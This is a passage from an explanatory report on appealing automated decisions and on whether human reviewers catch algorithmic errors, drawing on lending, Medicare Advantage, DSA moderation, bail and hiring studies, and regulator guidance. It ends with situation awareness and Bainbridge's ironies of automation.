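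Even if the bank now approves the loan, the missed payment may remain in the credit bureau's file, where the next lender will see it. The bank should forward the evidence to the bureau. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell those it has passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the Romanian case, Appeals Centre Europe recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the "strike" from the user's account, so that the mistake wouldn't count against the user later.

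The last step is to repair the harm. A bank can offer the interest rate that applied on the day of the refusal, and an agency can refund a penalty with interest. If an employer or a ride-hailing company only restores access after six weeks, without doing more, the worker has still lost six weeks' income. Some harm cannot be repaired, such as the loss of a flat to another buyer.

### Opting out

An opt-out lets a person refuse an automated system before it makes a decision. She doesn't have to show that anything went wrong, but she has to act before she knows the result.

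From 1 January 2027, California's regulations will let people opt out of automated decision-making for significant decisions. Taft points out that a business will in practice need another process for those who do. However, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides a qualifying appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider information the person submits. A bank can therefore either maintain a human process for everyone who asks in advance or review only the decisions that people dispute. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal because it is cheaper.

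The loan applicant might do better with the appeal too. If she opted out, an officer would see the same missed payment in her credit file and might also refuse her. On appeal, she knows about the entry and can bring her bank statement. An opt-out is more useful to people who object to being scored at all, or whose circumstances a score handles badly, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes.

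Colorado's new act provides for human review after an adverse outcome, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that, on a small loan, an officer's time would cost more than the loan would earn. This argument is weaker if the officer reviews only the cases of people who ask. If a bank refuses 300 of its 1,000 daily applicants and one in ten of those refused appeals, it has 30 cases to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take five hours, compared with 167 hours for reading every application.

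### How many mistakes appeals correct

Suppose that a bank has wrongly refused 1,000 people. Sixty per cent of them read the notice, half of those see the error, 20 per cent of those who see it appeal, and 70 per cent of the appeals succeed. These rates are invented, but the calculation works for any procedure:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 42

The bank corrects 42 mistakes and leaves 958 people wrongly refused. Of those 958, 18 appealed and lost, and 940 never appealed, so the bank could study its appeals department closely and still miss nearly all of these errors. The table shows what the bank would gain by improving only one step.

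| Step | Current rate | Corrected if the rate rises by 10 points | Corrected if the rate reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the notice | 60% | 49 | 70 |
| Sees the error | 50% | 50 | 84 |
| Appeals | 20% | 63 | 210 |
| Wins the appeal | 70% | 48 | 60 |

The bank gains most by getting more people who have spotted an error to appeal. Only 20% of them do so now, the lowest of the four rates, so raising it to 30% would increase the number of corrected mistakes by half. Reviewers who made no errors would correct only 18 more mistakes. Raising all four rates by ten points would bring the total number of corrected mistakes to 101, because the gains multiply.

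In practice, the steps also affect one another. An explanation that names the disputed payment helps people see the error and send the right evidence, so it may raise three of the rates. A simpler form will bring in more appeals, including some from people the bank was right to refuse.

These extra appeals can change the reversal rate even if the bank makes the same number of mistakes. Suppose the bank also refused 9,000 people correctly, so that 10 per cent of its refusals are wrong. If 24 of the 9,000 appeal and lose, the bank reverses 42 of 84 appeals, or 50 per cent. If 780 appeal and lose, it reverses 42 of 840, or 5 per cent. The reversal rate among people who appeal therefore doesn't give the error rate among everyone the bank refused. It depends on who appeals, and people with strong evidence or professional help are more likely to appeal.

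### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, has the most complete figures. Insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals.

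That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9 per cent of all refusals. Nobody reviewed the 88.5 per cent that went unappealed. If everyone had appealed, anywhere between 9 and 98 per cent of refusals could in principle have been reversed. The true figure is probably well below 80.7 per cent, because doctors are more likely to help with an appeal they expect to win, but the data aren't enough to determine how far below.

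The newest figures, for 2025, are in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Six large insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. These figures don't show that reversals have become rarer, because the 2024 figures cover all insurers and include urgent requests. The insurers have to publish percentages, but not the number of appeals.

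Success rates on appeal vary with the kind of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by a federal inspector general on care after a hospital stay. For skilled nursing facilities, people appealed 18 per cent of refusals and won 95 per cent of those appeals. For long-term care hospitals, they appealed 36 per cent and won 36 per cent of those appeals. If people with the strongest cases appeal first, success rates should fall as more people appeal, as they do here, although the two kinds of care also differ in other ways.

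An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor supplied a missing document on appeal, not because it misjudged the original request. KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse refusals to keep cases from the independent reviewer, because losing at that stage lowers a plan's quality rating. If so, automatic outside review also helps patients whose cases never reach it. Even patients who win their appeals have their care delayed. An initial refusal held up care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

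None of these figures counts automated refusals separately. KFF thinks technology such as AI partly explains why insurers typically answer within about a day, but the insurers don't report which refusals software made or recommended. The figures therefore show how people use appeals but don't measure how often an algorithm was wrong.

### Content moderation under the Digital Services Act

A platform that removes a post or suspends an account in the EU must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, the statement must be clear and specific and refer to the law or the term of service that the user broke. The user can then complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also go to an out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The platform must cooperate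 with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decisions.

Automation plays a larger and better-documented part here than in Medicare Advantage. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, and platforms had labelled 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. The labels aren't reliable, though. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost instantly. Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that 94.1 per cent of TikTok's removals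 in the first half of 2026 had no human review.

Users have complained about 165 million decisions since the DSA began to apply, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025 alone, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1 per cent from 45.3 million complaints. Rates varied widely between platforms. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

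TikTok's figures show that a reversal rate can be very different from an error rate. The company reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6 per cent, meaning that only two or three of every 100 items the system acts against do not break the rules. Nearly half of complaints succeeded, leading to about 7.1 million reversals. That is only 2.8 per cent of the roughly 259 million actions TikTok reported taking on its own initiative for breaches of its terms.

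But the 2.8 per cent reversal rate is higher than the 2.4 per cent error rate implied by the precision figure. Reversals ought to be much rarer than mistakes, since TikTok received only about six complaints for every 100 actions. Either its moderation is less precise than it reports, or the numbers cover different decisions. The second is at least partly true, because users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported.

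Very few disputes go further. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of those decided, but a platform can lose by failing to send the content. Of the more than 10,200 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made between April 2025 and March 2026, 72 per cent were default decisions of this kind. Its staff disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases they could review. For suspended accounts the figure was 35 per cent, based on fewer than 150 cases.

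Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform changes its decision. Eder and colleagues report 2025 figures from User Rights showing that content ended up as the body recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted 69 per cent of the time at TikTok and less than 7 per cent of the time at Meta. The fifth condition for intervening, that a successful appeal can change the result, is therefore often not met for Facebook users.

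### What people want from an appeal

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review procedures for algorithmic decisions. The procedures differed in who carried out the review, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result.

In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, by contrast, being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that a reviewer who hears an appeal listens to the applicant, which someone overseeing the system may not do. If that is right, a bank that wants its customers to feel fairly treated should have its staff hear appeals rather than approve scores.

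An appeal doesn't always improve people's opinion of a decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation. None led participants to see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than they did without an appeal. Many participants objected to the rules themselves or to the use of automation, and an appeal about a single post can't resolve either objection. All three experiments measured opinions, so they don't show which procedure corrects the most mistakes.

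### Correcting more than one case

Huang and Grote point out that contesting a decision puts the burden of finding the error on the person affected, whereas developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable overall. In the invented example, 958 people have no remedy because of that burden. Other procedures can help some of them.

The most direct approach is to re-examine similar cases automatically. Suppose 10 of the bank's 42 successful appeals trace back to one store card company that recorded January payments wrongly. If the people who appealed are typical, about 240 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals have the same cause. The bank can search for refusals that include this company's January entries, check the entries with the company, and rerun the scores. This would correct nearly six times as many refusals as all the individual appeals did, without anyone having to read a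 notice. The bank should change decisions only in the customer's favour, so that people don't fear other customers' appeals. Individual appeals remain necessary because this method can't find one-off mistakes, such as a clerk's typing error. The bank also relies on them to discover shared causes like the store card company's error.

Collective complaints help when the institution won't look for a pattern itself. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online. Its staff disagreed with the platform in 68 per cent of the more than 1,000 cases they could review. But Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of these cases in which the platform carried out its decision, and it rules on each post separately without making general findings. The groups can still use the results as evidence, and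 Appeals Centre Europe passed case examples to EU regulators for a report on systemic risks. A regulator can impose wider changes, but slowly. The French complaint about Uber dates from 2020 and the fine from 2026.

Audits can measure the error rate that appeals leave unknown if the auditor picks cases at random. If an auditor checks 500 of the bank's 10,000 refusals and finds 50 wrong, the error rate is about 10 per cent, give or take 2.6 percentage points. Testers can also check the appeal procedure. HateAid, a German group that supports targets of online abuse, reported illegal content to platforms and complained when they refused to act. According to Arimont's summary in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), 24 per cent of HateAid's complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Both figures are lower than the platforms' overall reversal rates, perhaps because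 platforms treat complaints about other people's posts differently.

An auditor who, like the loan officer, has only the credit file would still miss the false entry. To learn that the applicant paid on time, the auditor would have to ask her or check with the store card company. This takes far more work than rereading the file but is practical for a sample of 500.

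## Whether human review corrects errors

A loan officer who checks the bank's refusals has the same problem as an auditor who sees only the credit file, because nothing in the file shows that the applicant paid on time. To correct the refusal, the officer must notice that it may be wrong, reach a better decision, and be willing and permitted to make it. An officer who phones the applicant and asks about the January payment may be able to do all of this.

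Reviewers can also do harm by overturning decisions that were right. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and an officer overturns 30 of the wrong refusals and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The bank had 100 wrong decisions before the review and has 115 after it, made up of 70 wrongful refusals that the officer missed and 45 loans that it should not have made. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

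e × d > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. An officer who catches 30 per cent of the wrong refusals has to overturn fewer than 30 of the 900 correct ones, or 3.3 per cent, to leave the bank better off.

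The limit gets stricter as the software improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, the same officer corrects six of them and must make fewer than six mistakes among the other 980 for the review to reduce total errors. A bank that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a bad loan can accept more wrongful approvals, but it still needs to know how many its officers make.

### Where reviewers fail

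Automation bias makes people less likely to notice a wrong output. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even though they could see the mammograms themselves. Dratsch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported that very experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time after a correct suggestion and 46 per cent after a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

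Other mistakes escape notice because the reviewer and the software both lack the information needed to detect them. For example, a reviewer can't tell from general knowledge that a record of a missed payment is false. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance for consultation, gives two examples of errors that a person could spot with general knowledge. Software might treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is confidential.

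A reviewer who suspects a mistake may not have a better answer, or may be unable to defend one. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm gave her a 9 for leadership based on her cover letter. The interviewer has only an impression with which to dispute a precise number. Time pressure makes such doubts easier to dismiss. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators who have seconds to assess a post that software has flagged.

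Employers can also discourage staff from acting on their doubts. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to change it, and some managers forbade changes. Research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the advisers' handbook said the system recorded every change, and that a trainer told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check.

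Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, had the power to stop a wrong one, and could have understood why it was wrong. EDPS reports that many nevertheless processed notices without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

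### Experiments on hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work performance, and decided how much of a loan of experimental money to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used the applicants' age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

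In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

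Participants followed the generic models as often as the fair ones, but followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This small influence was enough to change the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair models showed no such preference, and those who used the generic models, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic models also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair models didn't reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a system as without one.

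Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate at which participants followed recommendations as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a system's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation, whichever model it came from. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones, at about 92 per cent compared with 85 per cent, though the researchers didn't check these figures on a separate set of applicants. A participant who ignored the generic system to be fair could therefore expect to lose money, much as a recruiter who did the same might disappoint an employer.

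Thirteen participants then took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They thought they were better than software at judging interviews and individual circumstances. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and worried that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

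In a later American experiment, participants followed the system much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and had usable data from 528. Participants didn't have to be recruiters. In each of up to four rounds, they had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés and pick three of the men to interview. Two of the men were White, two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth résumé was for a different kind of job, so the researchers could exclude rounds in which a participant wasn't paying attention. Names and memberships of student and community groups indicated each candidate's race.

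Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. The researchers simulated a severely biased system that recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Whichever group it recommended, participants picked more candidates from that group about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 per cent of the time for low-status jobs. When the simulated bias was more moderate, like the bias the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly.

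The 90 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because participants had to choose three people and couldn't pick equal numbers from both groups without including the unqualified candidate. Someone who accepted both recommended candidates and added a third from the other group would count as favouring the recommended group. Four of the résumés were equally good, so participants had no reason to reject the system's suggestion as a tie-breaker. In the European experiment, the applicants differed, and participants earned more if they chose well. These differences in design, along with the difference in participants, may explain much of the gap between the two results.

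The American result is still a problem for employers, because real shortlists often contain several good candidates. A manager who interviews two White candidates and one Black candidate for one job hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, and the discrimination shows only across many lists. Even a conscientious reviewer can't see the pattern when handling one list at a time. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them. When the system favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 per cent less likely to favour White candidates than without recommendations.

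### Judges and call screeners

Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret because researchers often can't see what would have happened under a different decision. A US bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, sometimes with a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts misconduct. If the judge detains someone the algorithm rated low-risk, nobody learns whether that person would have misbehaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes and applied them to bail decisions made in one US city from October 2016.

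When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In the inequality, d equals f for random overrides, so review helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would hide this difference, and a court that banned overrides would lose the improvements these judges made.

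Recommendations can also change a judge's incentives. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice takes the blame alone if that person commits a crime.

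More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve human review. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

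Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. Software gives them a risk score based on county records. A technical fault caused some of the data to be miscalculated, so screeners sometimes saw wrong scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared recalculated scores with the screeners' decisions and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later found that following the software alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and White children in the county were investigated, and that the screeners had reduced it to 9 per cent.

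The screeners knew what the caller had reported, which was information the software lacked. If a score suggested little risk but the caller had described a serious injury, the screeners had reason to doubt the score. The loan officer would be in a similar position after phoning the applicant. But bail judges also have information the algorithm lacks, such as what they hear in court, so extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides.

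*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person and increase it when the person was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so the averages don't describe current systems. The pattern may still matter, because as AI systems improve, they outperform their reviewers on more tasks. Wilson and colleagues' experiment is more recent, but it measured bias rather than accuracy, so it can't update the average.

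### Testing the remedies

One way to reduce automation bias is to have the reviewer record a decision before seeing the system's output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 participants. Making people decide first, wait for the output or ask for it reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing them explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that relies on staff feedback might drop those designs.

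Reviewers need more time if they decide each case before seeing the software's decision. A bank that refuses 300 applications a day would need 50 hours of staff time to give each one ten minutes, compared with two and a half hours at thirty seconds each. It could instead have officers decide a random tenth of the cases first, which would take five hours and show how far their judgment differs from the software's.

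Employers can also prompt reviewers to reflect before they start. Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment first took an implicit association test, in which people quickly sort words and pictures into categories to reveal unconscious associations. They then chose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often. The test takes about five minutes, but its effect is uncertain because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect may also fade as reviewers work through many résumés.

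Explanations have had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. But EDPS also cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when tasks were hard, explanations were simple and people had something to gain from being right. These results are compatible if explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. An officer reviewing a refusal can look up "one missed payment to a store card company on 5 January", whereas "high risk because of payment history" gives a reason without helping anyone test it.

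Employers can measure whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting errors. Airport scanners use Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught the weapon. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regular "mystery shopping" with misleading data or outputs. Neither estimates how much this improves detection.

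If the bank planted six false refusals among its 300 each day, and officers spent ten minutes on each, the exercise would take an hour of staff time a day. After 17 days the bank would have about 100 results. If officers caught 60 of them, it could estimate that they detect 60 per cent of such errors, give or take about 10 percentage points. The bank would have to choose the errors carefully, because officers can find a misplaced comma just by reading the file, but have to check other sources to find a false missed payment. It would also have to make sure that no invented refusal reached a real customer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, so it helps if the results aren't used to punish them.

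Smaller caseloads give reviewers time to find information that the software doesn't have. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. If reading a file and phoning the applicant takes 20 minutes, doing this for all 300 refusals would take 100 hours a day. But the software could identify the refusals that correcting a single disputed entry would reverse. If there were 60 of those, the officers would need only 20 hours a day, spent on the cases in which a false record matters most.

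A bank might also have two officers review each refusal. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second officer sees the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which neither sees the other's. Parallel review gives more independent judgments but takes twice as much staff time. Its effect also depends on how the bank combines the two decisions. Suppose both officers make the same share of mistakes as the officer in the opening example and that their mistakes are unrelated.

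| Rule for overturning a refusal | Wrong refusals corrected (of 100) | Correct refusals overturned (of 900) | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Either of two officers can overturn | 51 | 88 | 137 |
| Both officers must agree | 9 | 2 | 93 |

Requiring agreement is the only rule here that reduces the total, but it leaves 91 people wrongly refused. If the officers read the same file, their mistakes will be related, and both will miss the false entry.

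Reviewers also need protection to act on their doubts. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks they should be able to overrule an algorithm without being punished for a mistake, although their organisation should still check the quality of their work. Albright's finding suggests why this could matter, since judges seem to have made different decisions when a recommendation protected them from blame. A bank could give its loan officers similar protection by treating a bad loan the same way whether the officer followed the score or overrode it. This would lead to some additional bad loans, but the bank could limit the losses by capping the size of loans that one officer can approve against the score.

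Officers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The bank can see whether applicants an officer approved against the score repay their loans, but it can find out whether refused applicants would have repaid only by lending to a few of them as an experiment.

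Many organisations track how often reviewers override a system, but that rate alone is weak evidence of whether they correct errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to EDPS. That figure, like a low reversal rate at the bank, could result from either deference or an accurate system. The officer in the opening example overturns 7.5 per cent of refusals and makes the bank's decisions worse. An officer who overturned only 2 per cent would improve them if all of those refusals were wrong.

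### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) starts from evidence that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as policies expect. Letting a government use a controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees it therefore offers reassurance without much protection. It also makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a choice that the agency and the developer made. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, raised the same concern at a 2024 event, and it compares human intervention in such cases to a band-aid on a broken process.

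Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review the agency's case.

The call screeners in Allegheny County and the 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm count against a general claim that people can't correct algorithms. They don't conflict with Green's proposal, since an agency could run a trial with planted errors to find out whether its own staff can correct them.

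Another reply is that Green's test is one-sided. Nobody requires proof that loan officers or judges decide well before letting them work without software, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that people don't always decide better or more transparently. If the proof is expensive, an agency might keep a biased human process that an imperfect algorithm would improve. But software can repeat one mistake in every case it handles, so there is good reason to test it more thoroughly than a single officer. The agency could make the comparison fairer by testing its current process too.

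Defenders of human review can also argue that applicants have a claim to be heard, which doesn't depend on accuracy. But that claim is a stronger reason to let an applicant appeal than to have an officer routinely sign a file the applicant never sees. Green's critique is most convincing when applied to such routine signatures, and less convincing where a reviewer has separate information and the time to use it.

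### Guidance from two regulators

The EDPS accepts much of this critique. It treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and warns organisations not to use it to justify deploying a defective system. Its 2025 paper lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight, each with a case in which it failed. The Dutch guidance instead gives organisations questions to ask about their own procedures, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the guidance to 23 July 2025. The table matches the questions in the March consultation draft with the assumptions they address.

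| Part of the Dutch guidance | Questions for the organisation | Mistaken assumptions listed by EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| People | Can reviewers use information the algorithm lacks? Do they understand how it reaches its results? | Reviewers know what to do and are able to do it |
| Technology and design | Do colours, scores or the order of information steer reviewers? Can they correct the data? | Automation doesn't influence human judgment; explanations improve oversight; reviewers have adequate means to override |
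| Process | Do reviewers have enough time? Do they suffer consequences for overriding? | Reviewers have real authority to decide |
| Governance | Does the organisation train reviewers, test their work and act on what they report? | Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings; reviewers have fitting intentions |

The two documents have different purposes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) explains that the Dutch guidance covers human intervention that keeps a decision from being solely automated under Article 22. The consultation draft deliberately leaves open whether an organisation should use an algorithm for the decision at all, but warns that attention to procedure can distract from that question. The EDPS doesn't offer a legal interpretation, but it recommends stronger precautions for systems that only advise. If staff rely heavily on a system's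 recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design oversight to match.

The EDPS also lists assumptions about the technology that the Dutch questions barely cover. One is that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. The loan applicant's single missed payment would be too ordinary to trigger a handover.

By answering the Dutch questions, a bank could discover that its officers have thirty seconds per file and cannot amend a record. The draft is not a checklist, however, and neither regulator says how many minutes are enough or what share of errors a reviewer should catch. Two banks could give equally good answers even if one corrected most of its wrongful refusals and the other corrected almost none. To tell them apart, a regulator would need results from tests with planted errors, or from checking a sample of refusals against information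 outside the file.

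## Keeping a supervisor aware of what the system is doing

A supervisor watches a system that keeps acting while she thinks, whereas a loan officer can put a file aside and return to it later. In Baum and Laux's example, an operator oversees a fleet of warehouse robots. She may have had nothing to do for three hours when a robot stops in an aisle. She then has to notice, work out why it stopped, and decide what to do before other robots get stuck behind it.

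### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines, set out these three parts as levels in 1995. In the warehouse they would look like this:

1. Perception: the supervisor sees that robot 12 has stopped in aisle 7.
2. Comprehension: she understands that a fallen pallet is in its way.
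3. Projection: she expects four more robots to reach the aisle within two minutes.

Each level can fail separately. If the supervisor overlooks the robot's icon, a larger map may help. If she sees the icon but can't tell whether the robot is blocked or charging, she needs to know why it stopped, which a larger map won't show.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), an overview of 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies, reports that some researchers think the levels oversimplify how people keep track of events. People's expectations also determine where they look, so a supervisor who expects trouble in aisle 7 will check the camera there first. The levels still help a designer work out which kind of information is missing.

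Endsley also developed the best-tested way to measure awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions about each level. They might ask the warehouse supervisor which robots have stopped, which orders will be late and which aisle will fill up next. They then compare her answers with what was happening and restart the simulation.

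| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a simulation (SAGAT) | The operator answers questions while the task is on hold | Rarely practical during real work |
| Questions during the task | The operator answers one question at a time while working | Adds work, and the operator can look up the answer |
| Self-rating | The operator rates her own awareness afterwards | Reflects confidence more than awareness |
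| Observer rating | A trained observer scores the operator's behaviour | Inconsistent reliability |
| Eye tracking | A camera records where the operator looks | Covers perception only |

SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The best-known method of asking questions during the task detected the expected difference 64 per cent of the time. These figures come from Endsley's own meta-analysis and are based on the assumption that the expected differences existed. There is much less evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results.

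In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reported two studies in which freezing a task didn't affect people's normal behaviour. A warehouse company could use the method in a simulator. Only asking supervisors after each shift how well they had followed events would mostly measure how confident they felt.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance, but good awareness doesn't guarantee good performance. A supervisor may understand exactly what is wrong and have no control that fixes it, or may miss a problem that the robots resolve by themselves.

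### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation makes supervision hard. It is mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those same operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In practice, the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

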